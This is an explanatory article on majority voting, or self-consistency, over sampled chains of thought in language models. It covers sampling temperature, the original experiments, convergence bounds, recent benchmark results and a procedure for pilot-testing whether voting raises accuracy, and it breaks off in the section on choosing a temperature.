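# Majority Voting over Sampled Chains of Thought: Accuracy and Calibration

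## What majority voting over chains of thought is

Majority voting over chains of thought is a method for getting more accurate answers from a large language model. The user asks the model the same question many times, and each time the model writes out some reasoning and then an answer. Because the model's output is partly random, the reasoning differs from run to run, and sometimes the answer does too. The most common answer becomes the final one. The method takes more computing time but needs no extra training or second model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as self-consistency, and researchers still use both names.

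### How a model writes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". Their model assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". The program draws one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes fresh probabilities for the longer text. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 77%. Every token drawn becomes part of the input for all the later ones. The probability of a whole output $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$ for a prompt $X$ is therefore a product:

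$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

Temperature is the setting that controls how random each draw is. The model first produces a raw score $z_k$ for each candidate token. The program divides the scores by the temperature $T$ and then turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the textbook's four percentages are for temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 44% to 58% and cuts "that" from 8% to 2%. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, lowering "all" to 35% and raising "that" to 15%. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding, and repeated runs should give the same text. Lower temperatures tend to improve the text's quality and reduce its variety, according to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). Voting needs some of that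 variety, because forty identical texts are equivalent to one vote.

### Why two samples can end in different answers

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get one from the large models of that time. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when its example gave only an answer, but when the example included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, so the steps help only if they come first. Today's reasoning models learn in training to write long reasoning before they answer, so they no longer need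 the worked examples. For this reason, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, left out the step-by-step instruction for such models.

The answer depends on the reasoning, which is sampled at random, so a single token can change the result. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of asking a model who the British head of state is. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. To look for such forks, they went through a finished answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 token by token, substituted each likely alternative, and had the model complete the text many times from there. Across seven tasks, they found many single tokens, including some punctuation marks, that changed the mix of final answers. On one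 trivia question, the completions favoured the correct name, Robin Tunney, up to the 34th token of the original answer, and from that token on favoured a wrong one, Mia Sara.

Bigelow and colleagues also point out that by the time a model reaches its answer, the preceding text has almost completely determined what that answer will be. The last few tokens then have probabilities near 100%, even if another run would have ended with a different answer. The probability of the written answer is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the answer was at the start, and running the reasoning again from the beginning gives a much better one.

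### The procedure

Wang and colleagues illustrate their three-step method with a problem about selling eggs. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she make every day?

1. Prompt for reasoning. The prompt holds one or more worked examples, such as the one about tennis balls, followed by the question.
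2. Sample. The model answers several times at a temperature above zero. In the slides with which Wang and colleagues presented the work, there are three samples. One takes both uses away at once, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and gets 18 dollars. Another adds up the eggs Janet uses, 3 + 4 = 7, then sells those seven instead of the nine that are left, and gets 14. The remaining one subtracts in two stages, 16 − 3 = 13 and 13 − 4 = 9, and gets 18.
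3. Count the final answers. The program picks out the number at the end of each sample and discards the rest. The answers are 18, 14 and 18, so it returns 18, which is correct.

Greedy decoding on the same problem gave 14, by the same slip of selling the wrong seven eggs.

With $m$ samples that end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the vote is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

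where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if sample $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The fraction of samples that gave an answer is its vote share, here two thirds for 18 and one third for 14. "Majority" is a loose word for this rule. *Slim-SC* (2025) uses the stricter term, plurality voting: an answer with 40% of the votes wins if no other answer has more.

The method rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do, because mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In the egg problem, two lines of reasoning lead to 18. But mistakes can also agree, since the greedy text and one of the three samples made the same one, and with a little bad luck two of the three samples would have made it.

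The vote count ignores the quality of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues show two samples that correctly deny that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One of them uses slightly inaccurate population figures but still gets a full vote. It is hard to say in general how often a sample reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, but Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found only two that were right by coincidence.

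### Summing out the reasoning

Wang and colleagues describe the vote as marginalising, or summing out, the reasoning. Write $x$ for the question with its prompt, $r$ for a chain of thought and $a$ for a final answer. *Language Model Cascades* (2022) splits the probability that the model produces both into two factors, the probability of the reasoning and the probability of the answer given that reasoning. Adding up over every possible chain of thought leaves the probability of the answer alone:

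$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid r, x)$$

For a question $x$, the answer distribution gives the probability $p(a \mid x)$ that a single sample ends in each possible answer $a$. It depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so changing the temperature changes it.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly because there are far too many possible chains of thought, but sampling can estimate it. The model produces each chain with the same probability that the chain has in the sum, so an answer's unweighted vote share equals, on average, its probability in the answer distribution. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, and the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-consistency in these terms. The estimate is rough with three samples and improves with more.

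The most probable answer can differ from the answer at the end of the most probable chain. Suppose that on the egg problem the likeliest single chain has a probability of 10% and ends in 14, while the chains that end in 18 each have a probability of at most 2% but together make up 60%. A search for the likeliest chain returns 14, while a vote over enough samples returns 18. Greedy decoding is a crude search for the likeliest chain, which is one way to see why voting can beat it.

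Some methods raise accuracy by favouring complete outputs with high probability under the model. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that methods should instead favour answers supported by many plausible lines of reasoning, because a complete output combines a piece of reasoning with an answer. Their method concentrates the answer distribution, and it did better on mathematics and coding tests while running orders of magnitude faster.

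### The founding experiment

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2023) tested majority voting on UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of GPT-3. They used the same worked examples as Wei and colleagues, drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and averaged the results over ten runs. The baseline was a single chain of thought generated by greedy decoding. Their best-known results are on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset.

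| Model | Parameters (billions) | Greedy, % correct | Vote over 40 samples, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 175 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| PaLM | 540 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 175 | 60.1 | 78.0 |

The standard deviation across the ten repetitions was at most half a point. Gains on other tasks were mostly smaller. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the vote raised PaLM's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.7%. UL2 scored zero with and without the vote when asked to join the last letters of four words.

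The size of these gains depends on the baseline, because a single random sample is often less accurate than the greedy answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and averaged 19.7% with one sample. A vote over five samples scored 24.9%, so most of its gain over a single sample only made up for the accuracy lost by sampling.

Was the gain due to the vote over reasoning, or would any way of spending the extra computation have done as well? Wang and colleagues compared several alternatives:

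- Beam search keeps several of the likeliest partial texts as it goes along and returns the likeliest complete one. With ten beams UL2 got 16.1% on AQuA, against 25.3% for a vote over ten samples. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the figures were 11.3% and 12.3%, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs.
- Ranking by probability draws the same number of samples and returns the one whose text the model rates likeliest. On GPT-3 this improved on greedy decoding, but by much less than voting did.
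- Varied prompts give each voter a different prompt and decode greedily. With 40 different orderings of the worked examples, LaMDA reached 19.2% on GSM8K, against 27.7% for 40 samples from one prompt. PaLM got 59.6% from reordered examples and 58.9% from 40 different sets of examples, against 74.4%.

The comparison with varied prompts is the most informative, because it also takes a majority vote over 40 answers and changes only what makes the answers differ. Voting over randomly sampled answers improved accuracy far more than voting over answers from varied prompts. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text, which did not improve on a plain count.

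These absolute numbers are now out of date. Vendrow and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the best models had reached about 95% on GSM8K and that researchers rarely used it any more. They also found that the share of its questions that were mislabelled or badly written was larger than the share leading models reportedly got wrong. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, declared short text-only reasoning tests close to used up, including those with graduate-level science questions. It did note one GSM8K question, something of a trick, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong. We therefore can't use an 18-point gain for a model that starts at 56% to predict the gain for one that starts at 95%.

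### Voting and verifying

There is an older way to use many samples. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a second model that reads a question with a candidate solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. They drew 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score. In general, with a scoring function $G$ and sampled outputs $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$, this rule returns

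$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{Y_1, \dots, Y_N\}} G(y)$$

which Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, call best-of-N and set beside majority voting as the other standard way to combine samples.

Voting needs the correct answer to be the most common one, whereas a verifier can pick out a correct answer that occurs once in a hundred samples, provided it recognises it. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on 100 labelled solutions for each of 7,500 training problems. Its performance improved as the number of sampled solutions rose to 400 and then declined, which they attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also combined the two rules by taking a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions. With 100 samples, this worked best when only the top three to five were included.

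Plain voting doesn't use a scorer that must be trained and could be fooled, and anyone who can sample from a model can do it. Its usefulness depends on whether it makes answers more accurate for the given model and questions, and whether the vote shares indicate how likely an answer is to be right. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rises with agreement, the vote share of the winning answer, but a user would also want to know how often answers at a given level of agreement are right. When 30 of 40 samples agree, such answers could be right three times in four, nearly always, or only half the time.

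## Checking whether voting will raise accuracy

Voting helps on a question if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other, and hurts if some wrong answer is more common. As the number of samples grows, the vote shares approach the model's answer probabilities, so the most likely answer wins almost every time, whether it is right or wrong. Whether voting raises accuracy on a whole set of questions depends on how many questions of each kind it contains and how much voting changes the accuracy on each one.

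### What the vote converges on

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity. It gives the example of a question to which a model answers 111 with probability 40%, 1 with 25%, 2 with 20% and 702 with 15%. If 111 is correct, a single sample is right 40% of the time. With ties broken at random, a vote over three samples is right 44.6% of the time, over five 50.5%, and over forty roughly 85%. Voting helps even though the correct answer has less than half the probability, because the other 60% is split among three wrong answers. If every wrong answer had been 702, accuracy would have fallen to 35% with three votes and 32% with five, and would have approached zero as more votes were added.

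Two averages follow from this. Take $D$ questions $x_1, \dots, x_D$ with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_D$, and write $p_i = p(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the chance that one sample gets question $i$ right. Single-sample accuracy is the average of these chances:

$$A_1 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i$$

Limit accuracy is the fraction of questions whose most probable answer is correct. Leaving exact ties aside, it is

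$$A_\infty = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\Big(p_i > \max_{a \neq y_i} p(a \mid x_i)\Big)$$

Unlimited voting in effect rounds each question's chance of success up to 100% or down to zero. The change in accuracy is what the vote adds on the questions it wins, minus what it takes away on the questions it loses:

$$A_\infty - A_1 = \frac{1}{D}\Big[\sum_{\text{won}} (1 - p_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{lost}} p_i\Big]$$

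A model's limit accuracy, meaning the accuracy of its converged vote, changes with the temperature. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, varied the temperature on mathematics problems. As it rose, single samples became less accurate but limit accuracy increased, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0.

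### The vote margin

The speed of convergence depends on the vote margin $\Delta$, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the likeliest wrong one. In the example above it is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. To see why it matters, pick one wrong answer and score each sample +1 if it is correct, −1 if it gives that wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The scores average at least $\Delta$, and the wrong answer can only tie or win if they add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent draws strays from its mean, gives this a probability of at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$ for $n$ samples. With $m$ possible answers there are $m-1$ wrong ones to beat, so for a positive margin

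$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le (m-1)\, e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains a proof along these lines and adds up the errors over a whole dataset. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, replace $\Delta^2/2$ with a larger exponent,

$$s = -\ln\Big(1 - \big(\sqrt{p_{(1)}} - \sqrt{p_{(2)}}\big)^2\Big)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the probability of the correct answer and $p_{(2)}$ that of the runner-up. They also prove the converse. If a wrong answer is the likeliest, the chance that the vote comes out right is at most $e^{-ns}$, with $p_{(1)}$ now the probability of the wrong answer and $p_{(2)}$ that of the correct one. So errors disappear exponentially fast on questions with a positive margin, and correct answers disappear just as fast on questions with a negative one.

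These bounds are more useful for understanding the shape of the curve than for setting a sample budget. For the 40/25/20/15 question, the sharper bound requires about 230 samples to guarantee an error rate under 5%, but about 80 are enough. The bounds do give the right scaling, since halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this is unavoidable in the worst case, because with fewer than about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, the vote keeps failing on some questions with substantial probability.

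### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied juries that decide by majority vote. His theorem assumes, among other things, that there are two options and that the jurors are equally competent and more likely than not to be right (*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, 2026). If the jurors also vote independently, the chance of a correct verdict approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is instead more likely to be wrong, that chance approaches zero.

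With more than two options, jurors only need to be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, even if that probability is below one half. This is why 40% was enough above. On a four-option question, 26% would be enough if the wrong answers were spread evenly.

People who apply the theorem to AI usually worry about independence. That worry is justified for a committee of different models because, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), models trained on overlapping data pick up common biases and cannot be fully independent. Repeated samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, unless the provider reuses state between calls. But the theorem's other assumption fails, because a model that is right 70% of the time overall does not have a 70% chance of being right on every question.

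Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, compares two extreme cases. In one, the model has the same chance of being right on every question. If that chance is 70%, a vote over three samples would reach 78.4% accuracy and a vote over five 83.7%. In the other, the model always gets 70% of the questions right and always gets the other 30% wrong, so voting changes nothing. Single-sample accuracy is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to vote.

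### Two worked examples

Real sets of questions lie between those extremes. If a question has two possible answers, majority voting settles on the correct one as the number of samples grows, provided each sample has more than a 0.5 chance of being correct. Suppose that in set A, this chance is 0.9 for half the questions, 0.6 for 30% and 0.3 for 20%. In set B, it is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.45 for the other half.

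If each sample answers a question correctly with probability $q$, three samples give a correct majority with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. That is 0.972 for $q = 0.9$, 0.648 for 0.6 and 0.216 for 0.3, so accuracy on set A is 0.5 × 0.972 + 0.3 × 0.648 + 0.2 × 0.216 = 72.4%. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Samples | Set A, % correct | Set B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 67.5 |
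| 3 | 72.4 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| 41 | about 77 | about 63 |
| No limit | 80 | 50 |

The two sets look alike up to five samples. After that, set A's accuracy climbs slowly towards 80%, while set B's falls back and ends 17.5 points below its single-sample accuracy.

To see why, consider what two more votes do. They can change the result only if the earlier votes were one apart and both new votes go to the trailing side. Going from $2k-1$ to $2k+1$ samples therefore changes the chance of a correct vote by

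$$\binom{2k-1}{k}\,(2q-1)\,\big[q(1-q)\big]^k$$

which is positive for $q$ above one half and negative below it. In set B, the first extra pair of votes adds 7.2 points on the 0.9 questions and costs 2.5 on the 0.45 questions. The second adds 1.9 and costs 1.8. The third adds 0.6 and costs 1.5, and from there on every pair does net harm. The easy questions give up their gains quickly because the vote on them is soon almost always right. The narrowly lost ones decline for a long time, because a vote at 45% against 55% takes hundreds of samples to settle.

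Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived the best number of samples for a mixture of this kind. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions has a chance $q_1$ above one half and the rest have a chance $q_2$ below it, and accuracy rises before it falls, the peak is near

$$n^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\dfrac{\alpha\,(2q_1 - 1)}{(1-\alpha)(1 - 2q_2)}}{\ln\dfrac{q_2(1-q_2)}{q_1(1-q_1)}}$$

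For set B this gives 4.1, consistent with the flat peak between three and five samples. The same pattern appeared in practice with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions, where voted accuracy first rose with the number of calls and then fell. When the easy and hard questions were separated, accuracy kept rising on the easy ones and falling on the hard ones.

Taking more samples can lower accuracy, contrary to a common belief, although accuracy does rise on many benchmarks. The theory guarantees only that the vote will converge to the model's most likely answer. Accuracy rises when voting gains more on questions where that answer is correct than it loses on questions where it is wrong.

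*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains on newer models levelled off early and, in some configurations, became losses at high sample counts. It suggests that extra samples introduce noise on problems the model had already solved. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because more votes make a wrong result less likely on questions the model reliably gets right. The decline could instead come from questions where the correct answer narrowly loses the vote, as in set B, or from chance variation in a small test.

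### How much voting adds today

In the original experiment, voting raised accuracy on school mathematics by up to 18 percentage points for models that got about 60% right or less without it. The largest recent measurements of this kind are in *Best-of-∞*. Komiyama and colleagues drew at least 80 answers per question from 11 open-weight reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME; 30 problems each, with whole-number answers), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). The table covers the models they ran on all four benchmarks but omits the AIME 2024 results.

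| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA, one sample | GPQA, limit | MATH500, one sample | MATH500, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 94.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 62.6 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
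| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 |

Limit accuracy was higher than single-sample accuracy in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark tested. On AIME 2025, the gain ranged from 4 percentage points for the strongest model to 23 for the weakest, Datarus-R1-14B, which went from 37% to 60%. On MATH500, where the models started near 95%, the gain was mostly under 2 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 samples on every benchmark.

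The smaller gains on GPQA may partly come from its format. AIME answers can be any whole number up to 999, so wrong answers can spread across many values, while a GPQA question has only three wrong options. The AIME figures are also coarse because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. The 90% limit for GPT-OSS-20B means that it got three problems wrong. Komiyama and colleagues also dropped answers that their program couldn't read, which makes some of the weaker models look more accurate than they are.

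Voting can also change which model is best. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B is level with MetaStone-S1-32B on a single sample but ten points ahead in the limit of many votes. A model chosen by its single-sample score may therefore not be the most accurate once voting is added.

Laboratories have also used majority voting to raise their published scores. Chen and colleagues cite Google's Gemini Ultra, which set a record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with a majority vote over 32 chains of thought. Such a score shouldn't be compared with another model's single-sample score.

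#### Frontier models on the LSAT

Voting has less room to raise accuracy when the model is stronger. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past papers of the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Ku drew five samples per question and compared the first with the vote over all five. An earlier run of the same questions, with one sample each, gives a second baseline.

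| Model | First of the five samples | Separate single-sample run | Vote over five | All five samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 92.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7 | 56.7 | 62.6 | 35.3 |
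| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 44.6 |

Ku calls the gains for the frontier models too small to matter. Each is under 2 percentage points, but the reduction in errors could be large. GPT-5's first sample got 28 questions wrong and the vote got 10 wrong, correcting 18 answers and spoiling none. However, the separate run was nearly as accurate as the vote for GPT-5 and the next three models in the table, so the gain over that run was small. I would trust this smaller estimate, because one sample per question is a noisy baseline. The average accuracy of all five samples would have been a better one. On a newer 77-question test, which none of the models could have seen in training, the vote corrected at most two answers for any of the first six models.

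The first six models gave the same answer in all five samples on about nine questions in ten, and Ku reports that the questions they missed mostly got the same wrong answer every time. The two small models' answers varied far more, and voting raised their accuracy four to five points over their first sample. For the 7B model, voting corrected 98 answers that were wrong in the first sample but lost 58 that were right.

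The models in this test date from 2025. Newer models are stronger, but some of what makes them stronger may also make voting less useful. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that turning on a model's reasoning mode makes two wrong samples more likely to give the same wrong answer.

#### Scoring students' answers

Voting can help even less on judgements that a model makes consistently. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) had models mark 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics. There were 2,100 marks, each a yes or no on one criterion, and the majority of three human raters set the correct mark. Frohn measured agreement with the humans by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

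| Model | One call, temperature 0 | One call, temperature 1 | Seven votes, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Going from one vote to seven added about 0.01, which wasn't statistically significant, because each model agreed almost perfectly with itself from call to call and so repeated its misreadings of the marking scheme along with its correct marks. The first column shows why the baseline matters. Comparing seven votes with a single call at temperature zero would have shown a gain of 0.197 for GPT-5.4 Nano, but 0.186 of that came from the change in temperature. Frohn ran the models with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the result may not hold for longer chains of thought.

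#### When most questions get worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on each question separately. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times each. Bahuguna said that voting backfired on a question if a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. This happened on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, even though voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

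Both results can hold because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of answering correctly on each of 60 questions out of 100, where some wrong answer is more likely, and a 65% chance on each of the other 40. Single-sample accuracy is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 65% = 35%. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls to zero on the 60 questions, a loss of 15 points each, and rises to 100% on the 40, a gain of 35 points each. Overall accuracy rises to 40%, although voting lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions. In Bahuguna's data, a few questions gained as much as 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, while the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

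The backfire rates are less alarming than they sound. If the most likely answer to a question is wrong and the correct one turns up at all, enough votes will always lower the chance of success. The backfire rate is therefore close to the share of questions the model usually gets wrong, which has to be large on a test where the vote gets only 37% right. For someone who wants the most correct answers overall, the average is what matters. The per-question rates matter if a user would otherwise rely on an answer with a 15% chance of being right, but few people should rely on such an answer.

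On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the hypotheses, voting over 64 samples left Qwen's accuracy at 31.8%, the same as with one sample. Llama's starting accuracy is barely above the 25% that guessing would give, so its results are weak evidence. Both models are also small. Bahuguna tried to repeat the test on three reasoning models but couldn't do it on a small budget, so we can't assume these rates are typical of current systems.

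### A pilot test

A user can't predict from these results how voting will affect a particular model's accuracy on a particular kind of question. The only way to find out is to test voting on questions with known answers. Without those answers, the user can measure how much the samples agree but not whether they agree on the correct answer.

1. Collect labelled questions of the kind the system will face, preferably a few hundred. With 200 questions and accuracy around 70%, the standard error on the accuracy is about 3 points.
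2. Draw 20 to 40 samples per question, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit as in real use, and keep every final answer.
3. Compute single-sample accuracy from all the samples: the share of correct ones for each question, averaged over questions. This is much steadier than scoring the first sample alone.
4. Compute voted accuracy at 3, 5, 9 and more samples. For each size, draw many random subsets of the stored answers, take the vote in each, and average. Bahuguna used up to 2,000 subsets per question. The figures for sizes close to the full pool are less reliable, because the subsets are then nearly identical.
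5. Sort the questions into those where the correct answer leads, those where it appears but is outvoted, and those where it never appears. Set ties apart.

Li and Long published a count of this last kind for the 500 MATH500 problems, with nine samples per problem.

| Model | Correct answer leads | Tied | Appears but outvoted | Never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
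| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 20.6% |

The first column is a rough estimate of limit accuracy. If it is no higher than single-sample accuracy, voting isn't worth the extra samples. Another way of choosing among the samples, such as a verifier, might find the correct answer to the outvoted questions. No method of choosing can help with the questions in the last column, which need a better model or a better prompt. For both of these models, the value in the last column is three times the value in the column before it.

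Nine samples are too few to be sure which column a question belongs in. A correct answer with a 5% chance per sample is missing from nine samples 63% of the time, but from forty samples only 13% of the time, so some of the "never" questions would move to "outvoted" with more samples. A question with a small margin can also land in the wrong column.

A screening test that requires less sampling uses two samples per question. Liu shows that for questions with two possible answers, and single-sample accuracy above 50%, a majority vote over three samples is certain to be more accurate than one sample if pairs with exactly one correct sample are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. The guarantee still holds with more than two possible answers, because a correct answer with more than half the votes always wins. On two sets of yes-or-no language questions, the test correctly identified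 settings where voting raised accuracy by more than half a point.

But two samples give little information about larger votes. In set A above, 31.8% of pairs would have exactly one correct sample and 15.1% would have none. In set B the figures are 33.8% and 15.6%. Both sets correctly pass the test, since three votes do help in both. By Liu's formulas, though, limit accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 100% for either set, and the true values are 80% for A and 50% for B. A user who plans to draw more than a handful of samples needs the full pilot.

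Small gains are also hard to detect. The two accuracies should be measured on the same questions, so that only questions where the two results differ add noise. Li and Long used a deliberately strict statistical method and needed 935 GSM8K questions to establish that nine votes beat one for Qwen2.5-7B. Bounding each accuracy separately, without using the pairing, would have required about 21,000. On the harder MATH500, where the gain was larger, 397 questions were enough.

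Trying many prompts, temperatures and sample sizes and reporting the best score overestimates accuracy. Li and Long ran 25 such combinations on GSM8K with GPT-4.1 mini, picked the best on 150 questions, and computed an upper limit on its error rate. That limit should be too low only 5% of the time, but on fresh questions it was too low 22.5% of the time. Choosing the setting on one part of the labelled questions and measuring its accuracy on the rest avoids this problem.

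## Drawing the samples and counting the answers

The accuracy of a vote also depends on the temperature, the prompt, and the program that extracts the final answers. A poor choice of any of these can lower accuracy by more than voting raises it, so a pilot test should use the same choices as the final system.

### Temperature

Voting needs a temperature above zero, because otherwise all the samples are the same. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how a question's chance of success changes with the temperature in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* Using four models, they drew about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solves the question, the chance of success starts at 100% and falls as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding fails, the chance starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then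 falls. For many easy questions that greedy decoding fails, the peak is at a temperature just above zero, so a little randomness is enough to avoid the wrong greedy answer.

Too high a temperature moves probability off the correct answer because there are far more bad next tokens than good ones. Du and colleagues simulated this with 10 good tokens and 30,000 bad ones whose raw scores are lower by 10. Ignoring the small differences they allowed among the good tokens, the temperature formula gives a 0.2% chance of drawing a bad token at a temperature of 0.7 and 12% at 1.0. In their simulation, one bad token also makes another more likely, so errors build up over a long text.

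A vote can tolerate more randomness than a single sample. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues found that varying PaLM's temperature, which they normally set to 0.7, changed the vote's accuracy little. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), whose tests included multiple-choice mathematics questions, reports that a higher temperature made single answers worse but improved votes over three or five answers.

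Li and colleagues found that accuracy with unlimited votes often peaks at a temperature near 1.0, but that the best temperature falls as the number of samples shrinks. A high temperature spreads the probability over more answers, and a small vote often picks the wrong answer when the margin between the top answers is narrow.

Du and colleagues ran the most useful test for choosing a default temperature. They had 13 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters solve 200 competition problems from the MATH dataset and voted over 128 samples. The table gives the average accuracy lost by using one temperature for every model instead of each model's best one.

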